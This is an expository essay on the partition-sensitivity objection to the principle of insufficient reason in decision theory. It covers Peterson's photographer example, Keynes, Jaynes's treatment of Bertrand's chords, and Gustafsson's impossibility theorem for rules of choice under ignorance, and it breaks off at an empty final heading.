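# The partition-sensitivity objection to the principle of insufficient reason

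## The rule of equal probabilities and the objection to it

The principle of insufficient reason, or principle of indifference, assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. A person who picks up an unfamiliar die, for example, gives each of its six faces a probability of 1/6. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, the principle is part of a method for choosing when nobody knows how likely the relevant possibilities are. One lists the possibilities, gives them equal probability, and takes the option with the best average result. The partition-sensitivity objection is that this average depends on how the possibilities are listed. Someone who splits one possibility into two and runs the method again may reach the opposite choice, although she has learned nothing new. Martin Peterson's textbook *An Introduction to Decision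 Theory*, first published in 2009, contains a well-known statement of the objection.

*The Principle of Indifference*, a short history of the idea, traces the principle to Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars conjectandi* (1713), where Bernoulli treated the balls in an urn as equally likely to be drawn because he saw no reason why one should come out more readily than another. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace based the theory of chances on "equally possible cases", meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. Johannes von Kries named it the principle of insufficient reason in 1886, and John Maynard Keynes renamed it the principle of indifference in 1921.

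### Choosing without probabilities

Decision theorists usually represent a choice with a decision matrix, a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. A state is a way the world might be that affects an option's outcome and that the chooser does not control. The states must form a partition, which means that exactly one of them must be true. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an online primer by crazy88 and a co-author, uses an example from Peterson in which a homeowner can insure a $100,000 house against fire for $100.

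| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| Take out insurance | No house, $99,900 | House, −$100 |
| No insurance | No house, $0 | House, $0 |

If the homeowner knows how often houses like hers burn down, she faces a decision under risk, a choice in which the states have known probabilities. Decision theorists largely agree that in such cases the chooser should take the option with the highest expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the chooser wants it, and an option's expected utility is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by the states' probabilities.

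Things are less settled when the probabilities are missing. Peterson, in the chapter *Decisions under ignorance*, describes a diner called Jane who must choose between hamburger and monkfish in a newly opened bistro. Monkfish is excellent from a first-class chef and hard to cook, while almost anyone can manage a hamburger. Jane knows what she can order and what each order may lead to, but she knows too little about the kitchen to put any probability on a good chef. That makes hers a decision under ignorance: she knows the options, states and outcomes, but the states have no known probabilities. (Some writers call this "decision under uncertainty", a phrase that crazy88 reserves for cases where the probabilities are available.)

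Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, finds it puzzling that anyone could be in Jane's position, unable to assign even vague probabilities to the states. He may be right, but a person who always has probabilities must still have got them from somewhere. If she got them by spreading her confidence evenly over a list of states, the partition-sensitivity objection applies to her too.

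The simplest way to handle ignorance is to turn it into risk. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls the method the Laplace rule. It applies the principle of indifference to the states and then maximizes expected utility. With n states s₁, …, sₙ, each state gets the weight 1/n, so the expected utility of an option x is

EU(x) = (1/n) · [u(x, s₁) + u(x, s₂) + … + u(x, sₙ)],

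where u(x, s₁) is the utility of choosing x when s₁ is true. Since the factor 1/n is the same for every option, the rule amounts to adding up each row and taking the largest total. Peterson's name for the rule is the principle of insufficient reason, which other writers keep for the assignment of probabilities alone.

The rule applies only to people without relevant evidence. If the homeowner used it, she would put the chance of a fire at one half and, counting utility in dollars, would pay any premium below $50,000.

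In *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Sinn (1980) gives a serious argument for the rule when the chooser has no evidence, using two assumptions that most theorists of rational choice accept. An option with n prizes, one for each state, has n versions, made by moving every prize along one state at a time until each has been on every state once. The first assumption is that a chooser who knows nothing about the states cannot prefer one version to another, because a preference would show that she thinks some state more plausible than the rest. The second is the axiom of independence, on which replacing a prize in a lottery with an equally good one leaves the lottery as good as it was. A lottery in which a fair random device picks one of the n versions must therefore be exactly as good as the original option. In this lottery each original prize has a chance of exactly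 1/n, whatever the true probabilities of the states, so she has to value the original option as if every state had probability 1/n.

Sinn's proof is elegant, but he does not examine the number n. He starts from a list of n items and shows how someone who is ignorant about them must choose. The same proof works for a longer list of the same possibilities, with a larger n. Someone who is equally ignorant about the items on both lists is then committed to two sets of probabilities at once.

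### The umbrella and the photographer

Peterson's textbook makes the difficulty vivid with a traveller who wonders whether to pack an umbrella and knows nothing about the weather at her destination. If the states are rain and no rain, each gets probability 1/2. She might just as well distinguish heavy rain, moderate rain and no rain, and then each gets 1/3, so that the probability of rain of some kind has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Peterson remarks that the difference will sometimes affect the decision. He gives no payoffs, but they are easy to supply. Suppose that carrying the umbrella is a nuisance worth 3 units of utility and that getting wet costs 5. On the shorter list, going without has an expected cost of 2.5, and she should leave the umbrella at home. On the longer list the expected cost is about 3.3, and she should take it. A defender of the rule, Peterson concludes, has to hold that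 only one way of making up the set of states is correct, which he thinks rather implausible. (Nor does he think it enough to insist on symmetric states like the faces of a die, since questions such as whether Ann's marriage will be happy offer none.)

Puzzles of this kind go back to the eighteenth century, and some of them have an answer. Sinn recalls how Jean d'Alembert calculated the chance that a given side of a coin comes up at least once in two tosses. If it comes up on the first toss, the second is superfluous, so d'Alembert counted three cases, two of them favourable, and arrived at 2/3. The correct figure is 3/4, because one of his cases covers two of the four equally likely sequences of tosses. Anyone who thinks about how coins work can see the mistake, but the traveller has no similar mechanism for checking a list of cases.

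An example of Leonard Savage's, which Sinn also discusses, is harder to dismiss. Someone draws two balls from an urn that holds either two white balls, two black balls, or one of each. Listing these as three equally probable states gives the mixed pair a probability of 1/3. Listing "white, black" and "black, white" separately makes four states and raises the probability to 1/2. Sinn advises a person who cannot choose between the lists to treat them as equally probable, which gives the mixed pair a probability of 5/12. But this result depends on a new list, the list of lists, and adding another way of dividing the draws to it can change the probability again.

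The umbrella case has a weakness as an objection, because being caught in heavy rain is different from being caught in moderate rain. A defender of the rule could therefore say that the longer list is more accurate and that the traveller was careless to use the shorter one. Peterson's other case, from his chapter on the decision matrix, rules out this reply.

A photographer has heard that a famous actress will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York, and knows nothing about how likely each city is. He is in America and can stay there or fly to Paris. If he stays and she appears in either American city, he sells his pictures for $10,000; if she appears in Paris he gets nothing. If he flies, he nets $5,000 should she appear in Paris and $6,000 should she appear in America. (Peterson declines to explain how a photographer in Paris makes money from an actress in America, and nothing hangs on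 it.)

| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fly to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If dollars count as utilities and each city has a probability of 1/3, staying is worth $20,000/3, or about $6,667, and flying is worth $17,000/3, or about $5,667, so the photographer should stay. But the columns for Los Angeles and New York are identical. They are duplicate states, meaning that each option has the same outcome in both, so it makes no difference to this decision which of them is true. He might as well have written a single column, "Los Angeles or New York". Then there are two states with a probability of 1/2 each, staying is worth $5,000, flying is worth $5,500, and he should fly.

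Let p be the probability that the actress appears in Paris. Staying is worth 10,000(1 − p), and flying is worth 5,000p + 6,000(1 − p) = 6,000 − 1,000p. The two are equal when p = 4/9, so staying is better when p is below 4/9 and flying is better when p is above it. The three-city list puts p at 1/3, which favors staying, and the two-state list puts it at 1/2, which favors flying. A participant in *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, an online discussion of Peterson's example, puts the threshold at 4/11 because of a sign error in the value of flying. He suggests asking whether Paris is more or less likely than the threshold instead of asking what indifference requires. With the threshold corrected, this is still good advice for someone who knows a little about actresses, but the photographer in the example has no such knowledge.

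### Two steps that do not commute

According to Peterson, the photographer takes two steps that each look harmless, but the result depends on which he takes first. One step is to give equal probabilities to states whose probabilities are unknown. The other is to merge states that have the same outcome under every option, adding up their probabilities if these are known.

| Order of steps | Paris | Los Angeles or New York | Value of staying | Value of flying |
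|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities, then merging | 1/3 | 2/3 | $6,667 | $5,667 |
| Merging, then equal probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | $5,000 | $5,500 |

The two routes end in tables that have the same two columns and dollar amounts and differ only in their probabilities. Peterson calls such tables rival formalisations of one decision problem.

Peterson had worked on steps of this sort for some years before the textbook. He calls a rule transformative if it alters the description of a decision problem, for instance by changing its states or probabilities. In his doctoral thesis, *Transformative Decision Rules: Foundations and Applications*, he classes the principle of insufficient reason as one of these rules, along with the merging of states, which he credits to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In 2004 he argued that a reasonable set of such rules has to be permutable, which means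 roughly that the order of application makes no difference. In *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules*, Peterson and Hansson (2005) then characterized the order-independent rules by a single axiom, which also repaired a fault that Teddy Seidenfeld had found in an earlier attempt by Peterson.

By that standard, equal probabilities and merging should not be used together. One could keep both by fixing their order, for example by always merging first, but that choice would need a justification, and Peterson's 2004 result supports a view of framing on which the steps have no uniform order. Otherwise, one of the steps must be dropped or at least restricted. Merging looks like mere tidying, so suspicion falls on the equal probabilities.

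Several participants in the online discussion thought that Peterson had cheated. The most common complaint is that merging Los Angeles and New York first discards information. The photographer knows that they are two cities and that Paris is one. This knowledge breaks the symmetry between "Paris" and "Los Angeles or New York", and he can treat them as equally probable only by ignoring it. On this view, the three-city table is the right one and he should stay at home.

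Another participant was equally confident of the opposite verdict, from a close reading of Peterson's merging rule. On this reading, the rule permits adding probabilities only when they are known, and the photographer does not know that each city has probability 1/3. He assigned those numbers because he knew nothing, so he has to merge first, then assign probabilities of 1/2, and fly.

Peterson answers that it seems "question begging" to claim that either table must be better than the other. The disagreement among his critics tends to support him. The complaint about lost information is partly right, since the merged table leaves out a fact that the photographer has. But the fact that America contributes two names to the list is relevant to where the actress is only if each name should carry equal weight, which is the point in dispute. One participant asked what happens if we divide Paris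 into two districts. There are then four states, the probability of Paris returns to 1/2, and the photographer should fly after all. A defender of the three-city table replied that the example works only with meaningless labels, three properties A, B and C about which we know nothing more. The other side then proposed calling them A1, B1 and B2. It is hard to see how the defender could answer this without appealing to some fact about cities that makes them the proper unit, and the example contains no such fact.

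### How far the problem reaches

One might hope that Peterson picked unusual numbers. He did not. Suppose there are two options, x and y, and two states. Let a be the utility of x minus the utility of y in one state, and let b be the same difference in the other. Now split the a-state into m duplicates and the b-state into k duplicates. The list has m + k entries, each with probability 1/(m + k), and so

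EU(x) − EU(y) = (ma + kb) / (m + k).

The denominator is always positive. The choice therefore depends only on the sign of ma + kb.

If a is positive and b is negative, the rule ranks x above y when m/k is greater than −b/a, and y above x when it is smaller. Since m and k can be any positive whole numbers, there is always a list that favors x and another that favors y. If x is at least as good as y in both states and better in one of them, ma + kb is positive for every m and k, so no amount of splitting will reverse the choice. With more than two states, too, duplication can reverse the ranking of two options exactly when each is better than the other in some state. Nearly every choice worth thinking about meets this condition, because a decision rule is hardly needed when one option is at least as good in every state.

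For the photographer, let x be staying. The difference is −5,000 in Paris and 4,000 in America. Counting each state once gives a sum of −1,000, so he flies. Counting America twice gives 3,000, so he stays. In Gustafsson's example, one option has utilities 8 and 2 and the other has utilities 1 and 7, so the differences are 7 and −5. These sum to 2, and the first option wins with an expected utility of 5 against 4. Splitting the second state in two changes the sum to 7 − 10 = −3, and the first option loses with an expected utility of 4 against 5.

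The a-state has probability m/(m + k), which can be any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The rule was supposed to supply probabilities where there were none, but whoever writes the list determines which probabilities it gives.

With three or more options, splitting states can make an option the sole winner only if some assignment of positive probabilities to the original states would also do so. For example, an option worth 4 in both of two states can never beat both an option worth 10 in the first state and 0 in the second and an option worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second, because at least one of those two always averages 5 or more.

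A more important limit is that the algebra allows lists few people would accept as a natural way to describe anything. If x gains 1,000 in one state and loses 1 in the other, reversing the choice takes more than a thousand copies of the losing state for each copy of the winning one. The objection is strongest where the stakes on the two sides are roughly balanced, because a division someone might innocently have chosen, such as cities instead of countries, is then enough to reverse the choice.

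So the algebra alone does not refute the Laplace rule. The objection also needs the claim that the competing lists are equally good, and a claim about what rational choice may depend on. Gustafsson, who considers this the most influential objection to the rule, puts its core briefly: the division into states seems arbitrary, and if the ranking of the options depends on that division, the ranking is arbitrary too. (Formally, the rule violates an axiom on which splitting a state into duplicates should make no difference.) Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

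1. The Laplace rule gives every state on the list equal probability.
2. Some decision problems have several equally good partitions.
3. Applied to these partitions, the rule can yield opposite choices.
4. A rational verdict should not turn on an arbitrary choice between equally good descriptions of the same problem.

Therefore, the Laplace rule is not a rule of rational choice.

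## Is there one right way to divide the possibilities?

Premise 2 would be false if every decision problem had a privileged partition, meaning a list of states that is the only right one for applying the principle of indifference. The photographer's reversal would then be no more worrying than d'Alembert's mistake about the coin, since one of the two tables would be wrong. Keynes proposed a test that acceptable lists must pass. Later writers have tried to find the right probabilities in other ways, and one of them, Sinn, does without a privileged partition.

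### Alternatives that cannot be split

In chapter 4 of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes shows that the principle leads to contradictions when unrestricted. One of his examples is a book whose cover we have not seen. We have no reason to think it red rather than not red, so red gets probability 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total cannot exceed 1. Another example, which is the photographer's problem with France in place of Paris, concerns a man's home country. If we know nothing about the size or population of countries, France seems as likely as each of Great Britain, Ireland and the British Isles. But if France, Great Britain and Ireland are equally probable, then the British Isles are twice as probable as France.

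Keynes's remedy is to require indivisible alternatives. The principle does not apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that one of them splits into further alternatives of the same form. "The British Isles" fails this test because it splits into Great Britain and Ireland, which are also countries the man might come from. "Not red" fails because it covers black, blue and other colors. By the same reasoning, "America" fails because it splits into two cities where the actress might appear, so the photographer should use the three-city table and stay at home.

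Whether a list of possibilities meets this condition depends on what counts as the same form. Great Britain contains England, Scotland and Wales, which many people also call countries. But if "country" means a sovereign state, Great Britain and Ireland belonged to a single country when Keynes's book came out. We have to decide what a country is before we can apply the condition, and knowing nothing about the man does not help us decide. The umbrella example is worse because rain can be divided without end. It splits into heavy and moderate rain, heavy rain splits into amounts above and below some number of millimetres, and so on. No list of amounts meets the condition, so the principle gives the traveller no probabilities.

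Keynes could accept this because he thought many probabilities have no numerical value, and a theory of belief can leave a question open. But the traveller still has to decide what to pack. A version of the Laplace rule that applies only to indivisible states avoids the contradiction because it doesn't apply to her case, so it can't help her decide.

Peterson's case of Ann's marriage suggests that such gaps would be common. If we list the possibilities as being in love and not being in love, the principle gives love a probability of 1/2. If we list them as being deeply in love, a little in love and not in love at all, it gives love a probability of 2/3. Love comes in degrees, so we can refine the second list indefinitely. Being a little in love and being deeply in love are also not counterparts in the way that two faces of a die are.

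A simpler rule, related to Keynes's condition, is to use the finest partition, the list with the most specific outcomes. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, explains why this rule fails and why it is still tempting. Suppose two coins are on display and we wonder how many show heads. Anyone who has done exercises with coins will replace the list "none, one, two" with four cases, because one head can come about in two ways. That is right if the coins were tossed fairly and independently, but we haven't been told that they were tossed. A collector might have arranged them so that visitors can see both sides, and then one head and one tail is certain. In other cases there is no finest partition. Colors form a continuous spectrum, and any band of wavelengths divides into narrower bands. Giving equal probability to equal bands of wavelength doesn't help, because those bands cover unequal ranges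 of frequency. The band from 400 to 500 nanometres covers 150 terahertz, while the band from 600 to 700 covers only about 70.

The problem also arises when the number of possibilities is finite. Norton describes a diamond-shaped checkerboard of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1 squares and columns of the same lengths. Someone has chosen a square, we do not know how, and we might be indifferent between the five rows or between the five columns. If each row has probability 1/5, the single squares at the top and bottom have 1/5 each. Both lie in the central column, which therefore has probability at least 2/5, but indifference between the columns would give it 1/5. A defender of the finest partition can answer that we should count squares, at 1/13 each. Keynes's condition, read literally, does not require this, because a row does not split into further rows, nor a column into further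 columns. Both lists therefore satisfy the condition, even though they give contradictory probabilities.

### Volume, density and the choice of unit

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, agreed that intuition is an unreliable guide to which events are equally possible. He proposed that we be indifferent between problems rather than events. If two people face problems that differ only in details the statement leaves out, they have the same knowledge and should assign the same probabilities. We then look for the transformations that turn the problem into an equivalent one, and for probabilities that these transformations leave unchanged.

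Another example of Keynes's shows what this can achieve. We know only that a substance has a specific volume, or volume per unit of mass, between 1 and 3. A uniform prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges, puts the probability of a volume between 1 and 2 at 1/2. But we could as well have asked about density, which is 1 divided by the specific volume and so lies between 1/3 and 1. Volumes from 1 to 2 correspond to densities from 1/2 to 1. A uniform prior on density gives this range a probability of

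(1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3) = 3/4.

Suppose that someone who knows exactly what we know measures volume in a different unit, so that every figure is multiplied by a constant k. The underlying weight of the range from a to b should therefore equal that of the range from ka to kb. Apart from a constant factor, only one measure has this property, and it gives the range from a to b the weight ln b − ln a. This is the log-uniform prior, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. The probability of a volume between 1 and 2 is now ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63. The corresponding range of densities, from ½ to 1, has the same probability, (ln 1 − ln ½)/(ln 1 − ln ⅓), because taking the reciprocal of a quantity reverses the sign of its logarithm.

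In his chapter *Indifference*, Bas van Fraassen works through this solution and counts it as a real but short-lived success. He reports a test by Peter Milne based on an old puzzle about wine and water. A glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of a mixture, with at least 1 of each liquid, and we want the probability that at least 5 are water. A log-uniform prior on the proportion of water gives about 0.27, while a log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. Log-uniform priors stay consistent under multiplication and division, but converting a ratio into a proportion also involves addition. Jaynes did not see how to apply his method to this puzzle. He suspected that the puzzle leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can respect all the resulting symmetries.

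### Bertrand's chords

Jaynes's main example was a problem that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1888. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. He gave three answers, each reached by spreading probability evenly over a different feature of the chord.

| Spread evenly over | The chord is longer if | Probability | Jaynes's verdict |
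|---|---|---|---|
| The chord's angle at a fixed endpoint | The angle is in the middle third of its range | 1/3 | Fails for changes of size and position |
| The chord's distance from the centre | The distance is under half the radius | 1/2 | Passes |
| The position of the chord's midpoint in the circle | The midpoint is in an inner circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area | 1/4 | Fails for changes of position |

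Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Jaynes replied that the question contains more information than people had noticed. He imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle and asked what we can infer from the details the problem leaves out.

The problem does not specify which way the observer is facing, so the probability that the midpoint falls in a given spot must depend only on the spot's distance from the centre. All three answers meet this requirement. The problem does not specify the size of the circle either, so an observer who looks only at a smaller circle with the same centre faces the same problem. Jaynes showed that the chance of a midpoint within distance r of the centre must then be (r/R)^q, where R is the radius and q is some positive number. The distributions behind the second and third answers have this form, with q = 1 and q = 2, but the one behind the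 first does not. Since long chords are those whose midpoints lie within R/2 of the centre, the answer is (1/2)^q, which could still be any number between 0 and 1.

Finally, the problem does not specify the circle's position. A straw that crosses one circle will usually cross a slightly displaced one too, and observers of the two circles should agree about the probabilities of the straws they both see. Only q = 1 meets this requirement, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes notes that this requirement would have been enough without the other two. He and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chords from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

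The experiment is evidence about people who toss straws. Jaynes grants that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. He attributes the match to the throwers' lack of skill, since people who cannot be sure of hitting the circle can hardly produce one pattern on it and a different pattern an inch to the left. That is a good explanation, but it relies on knowledge about throwers, and Bertrand mentions neither throwers nor straws in his question.

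Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, concludes that Jaynes has solved a restricted version of the paradox but not the original. Shackel points out that to spread probability evenly over infinitely many chords, we first need a way to measure how large a set of chords is. No measure is the natural one, since a chord is a set of points in the plane, not a single point. We can match chords with angles, distances or midpoints and use the measures on those, but there are infinitely many ways to do this, and he thinks it likely that some measure would give any answer we like.

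Jaynes's argument is also conditional. If the problem has a definite solution, that solution cannot depend on where the circle is. Jaynes recommends presuming that a problem has one until somebody proves otherwise, partly out of courtesy to the person who posed it. But the partition-sensitivity objection casts doubt on exactly that presumption. Not having been told the circle's position is different from knowing that its position makes no difference to the chords, and someone who knows the latter is not ignorant. Van Fraassen similarly argues in *Indifference* that the method always rests on assumptions that may not fit the physical situation.

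Jaynes's method does no better for the photographer than it did for wine and water. If shuffling the names of the three cities leaves his problem unchanged, each city has probability 1/3, but if exchanging "Paris" and "America" leaves it unchanged, each of those has probability 1/2. He cannot respect both symmetries, and he knows nothing that would help him choose between them.

Adlam (2024) concludes in *Against Self-Location* that an abstract description of the outcomes is not enough to identify the right partition. The partition that predicts well is the one that reflects the process producing the outcome. We do not give a die an even chance of landing on one just because we can describe the results as "one" and "not one". If someone drops a needle onto floorboards without aiming, we should treat all its angles alike, but not if she aims at the cracks. For Adlam, choosing a partition without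 knowing the process means guessing what the process is like. This seems right, and it means premise 2 needs a more careful reading. There may well be a best partition for predicting where actresses appear, but two lists can still be equally good as far as the chooser can tell. The objection needs only this, because the Laplace rule is meant for people who do not know the process.

### Changing the names

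Someone might insist on using only the symmetries that the chooser's information guarantees. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, defines this idea formally. If exchanging some of the names in a statement of everything we know produces an equivalent statement, then any claim must have the same probability as its renamed counterpart. For a coin that lands on one of two named sides, this gives each side a probability of 1/2. For Keynes's book, any probability of red between 0 and 1 satisfies the principle, because "red" is the only property in the language and so can't be exchanged with another. Similarly, for Bertrand's chords, the principle requires only that rotation leave the distribution unchanged, which permits every answer from 0 to 1.

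Swanson's version is consistent, but its results depend on vocabulary, much as the older principle's results depend on how the possibilities are listed. If a trial must end in "success" or "failure", with a separate word for each, the probability of success is 1/2. Yet "failure" here just means "not success", and Swanson's version gave no answer for "red" and "not red". When Swanson adds the information that success is good, the two words are no longer interchangeable, and the probability is no longer fixed at 1/2. The photographer seems to lose his probabilities in the same way. He knows that Los Angeles and New York are in America and that Paris is not, so he can exchange the two American cities with each other but not with Paris. The American cities get equal probability, but the probability of Paris, on which his choice depends, remains open.

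### Is the evidence really balanced?

Roger White defended the principle in a different way in 2010. The principle tells us what to believe if our evidence is symmetric, meaning that we have no more reason to believe one claim than the other. White argues that our evidence in the paradoxes is not symmetric. In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack sets out the argument using the example of a factory that is about to make a square. We know only that its sides will be up to 2 inches long.

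1. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side between 0 and 1 inch than a side between 1 and 2 inches, or the reverse.
2. We seem to have no more reason to expect an area between 0 and 1 square inch than an area between 1 and 2, or the reverse.
3. A side between 0 and 1 inch is the same thing as an area between 0 and 1 square inch.
4. If evidential symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, it follows that we have no more reason to expect a side between 1 and 2 inches than an area between 1 and 2 square inches.
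5. But a side between 1 and 2 inches means an area anywhere between 1 and 4 square inches. The claim about the side covers everything that the claim about the area covers and more besides, so we have more reason to believe it.

The last two steps contradict each other, although none of the five mentions probability or the principle of indifference. White concludes that the first or second step is wrong because at least one of those pairs was never evenly balanced, and that the principle has nothing to do with the contradiction. The same reasoning applies to the photographer. If Los Angeles were balanced against Paris, and Paris against America, then Los Angeles would be balanced against America, which contains it.

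Novack accepts the principle but thinks this defence commits us to too much. On this view, if one of the pairs is unbalanced, we have more reason to expect, say, small squares than large ones, even though by hypothesis we know nothing that bears on the matter. A reason we have no access to cannot guide what we believe. In Novack's example, Sherlock Holmes does not reason badly when he ignores DNA he cannot detect. White's argument also leaves the photographer not knowing which probabilities to use, because it implies that he is wrong about one of his symmetries without showing him which.

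Novack keeps both symmetries and gives up the assumption in step 4. In his counterexample, adapted from Branden Fitelson, a witness who glimpsed a getaway car looks at a series of color swatches. She cannot tell neighboring swatches apart, so she has no more reason to pick one than the other. But she may have more reason to pick the first swatch than the last, since their colors may be visibly different.

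This may save a principle of indifference, but not one that can support the Laplace rule. Novack's principle says only that a person with balanced evidence should not lean towards either claim, and she can satisfy it by suspending judgment. The Laplace rule requires numerical probabilities, and equality between numbers is transitive: if p = q and q = r, then p = r. No assignment of probabilities can give equal values to the two claims in every pair that Novack regards as balanced.

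### Averaging over the lists

Sinn advises treating the lists themselves as equally probable rather than looking for a privileged partition. The choice of list becomes the first fork in a tree. The chooser divides probability equally among the branches at each fork and multiplies the probabilities along the path to each outcome. For the mixed pair in Savage's urn, this means averaging the 1/3 from the list of three combinations with the 1/2 from the ordered list, which gives 5/12.

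But there are other ways to divide the draws. "Mixed" and "not mixed" also form a partition, on which the mixed pair has probability 1/2. With three lists the average becomes

(1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) / 3 = 4/9.

Sinn can't consistently reject the new list because "not mixed" lumps together two different results, white with white and black with black. He accepts the list of three combinations, which lumps together "white, black" and "black, white". To exclude the new list, he would need a test for acceptable lists, which is what Keynes was looking for. Shackel considers a related idea, called meta-indifference, for Bertrand's chords and rejects it too.

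The photographer's decision can change when he considers more lists, even if he learns nothing about the actress. His first two lists give Paris probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. The average, 5/12, is just below the threshold of 4/9, so he stays in America. Then someone mentions the list that divides Paris into two districts and keeps the American cities separate. It gives Paris 1/2, which raises the average to exactly 4/9, so the two options tie. A fourth list, with three districts for Paris, two for New York and one entry for Los Angeles, also gives Paris 1/2. The average rises to 11/24, and he flies to Paris.

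## Do other rules for ignorance escape the objection?

Without a privileged partition, a defender of the Laplace rule can still question premise 4, the premise that a rational verdict should not depend on an arbitrary choice between equally good descriptions. Applied to duplicate states, this premise becomes the axiom that splitting a state into duplicates should not change how a rule ranks the options. The mathematician John Milnor called this axiom column duplication in *Games Against Nature* (1951), an early axiomatic study of rules for choosing under ignorance. In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, Maskin (1979) thinks that it captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other axiom.

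The economist Ken Binmore also considers the axiom indispensable, according to Gustafsson, and asks why people who are completely ignorant should treat duplicates as different but equally probable states. Binmore argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that the principle of insufficient reason assumes the list of states is final. He finds it odd that someone could be so sure of the list while knowing nothing about how likely its members are.

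### Rules that ignore duplicates

Some well-known rules satisfy the axiom. Maximin selects the option with the best worst outcome, and duplicating a state cannot change an option's worst outcome. At worst, the photographer gets nothing if he stays and $5,000 if he flies, so under maximin he flies, however many American cities are on the list.

Minimax regret gives the same result. An option's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best option there, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regret is $5,000 for staying, in Paris, and $4,000 for flying, in America, so the rule selects flying. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome has weight α, staying scores 10,000α and flying scores 5,000 + 1,000α, so the photographer stays if α is above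 5/9. He has to choose α himself, but the list of cities does not affect the result.

But these rules ignore much more than duplicates. Schwarz imagines finding a discarded plastic bag in a park. Someone offers you a deal in which you pay a penny if the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed "R.H.S." in green ink, and receive a million pounds if it doesn't. Maximin requires you to refuse, because the worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny. The Hurwicz rule can avoid this result, but it considers only the best and worst outcomes of each option. If one option is worth 0, 1 and 10 in three states and another is worth 0, 9 and 10, the rule ranks them equally for every α, even though the second is never worse and is sometimes much better.

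### Gustafsson's theorem

Gustafsson proves that no rule can satisfy the duplication axiom together with four other conditions that he finds plausible. In plain words, the five conditions are:

- **Independence of added options.** Adding an option does not change how the others compare.
- **State symmetry.** If two options are the only ones available and differ only in that two states have swapped outcomes, they are equally good, provided that the chooser does not think either state more probable.
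- **Invariance under splitting.** Splitting a state into two duplicates does not change how the options compare.
- **Strong dominance.** An option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some state, is better overall.
- **Transitivity.** If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

The proof starts with two options and two states, which Gustafsson calls Situation Three. The numbers are utilities.

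| Situation Three | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 2 | 1 |
| o₂ | 1 | 2 |

Situation Four has the same two options, but with S₂ split into the duplicates S₂′ and S₂″. Situation Five adds a third option, o₃:

| Situation Five | S₁ | S₂′ | S₂″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o₁ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| o₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| o₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Situation Four is therefore the first two rows of this table. Situation Six is the last two rows, with o₁ removed. The argument runs as follows:

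1. In Situation Three, o₁ and o₂ are equally good, by state symmetry.
2. In Situation Four, they are still equally good, by invariance under splitting.
3. In Situation Five, they are still equally good, by independence of added options.
4. In Situation Six, o₂ and o₃ differ only in that S₁ and S₂″ have swapped outcomes, so they are equally good, by state symmetry.
5. In Situation Five, o₂ and o₃ are still equally good, by independence of added options.
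6. So in Situation Five, o₁ and o₃ are equally good, by transitivity.

But o₃ matches o₁ in S₁ and S₂″ and beats it in S₂′. By strong dominance it is better, which contradicts step 6.

Gustafsson argues that state symmetry does not tacitly assume equal probabilities, since maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule also satisfy it. A person who assigned probabilities to the states would be indifferent in Situation Three only if she thought them equally likely, but acting as if two states were equally probable in one situation does not commit her to doing so in every other.

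Each of the familiar rules must violate at least one of the five conditions. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties between the worst outcomes by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. The protective criterion is a related but less familiar rule.

| Rule | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Laplace rule | Invariance under splitting |
| Leximin | Invariance under splitting |
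| Maximin | Strong dominance |
| Hurwicz rule | Strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | Strong dominance and independence of added options |
| Protective criterion | Transitivity |

Minimax regret violates independence of added options, as the photographer's case shows. A third option might lose him $8,000 if the actress appears in Paris and make him $12,000 if she appears in America. Its largest regret is $13,000, so he will not take it. But it raises the regret of flying, if she appears in America, to $6,000, while the largest regret of staying is still $5,000. Adding an option he will not take therefore changes his choice from flying to staying at home.

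The theorem does not depend on the particular numbers in the tables. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) derives the same contradiction independently from axioms that Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Let m be the worst outcome and M the best. The first steps of Gustafsson's proof show that an option worth m, m and M is exactly as good as one worth m, M and M. An option worth m, n and M, where n is between m and M, is at least as good as the first and no better than the second, so it must be exactly as good as both, whatever n is. This is why, as Maskin reports, Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz could prove that a rule satisfying the duplication axiom and a few modest conditions depends only on the best and worst outcomes.

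### Does the objection prove too much?

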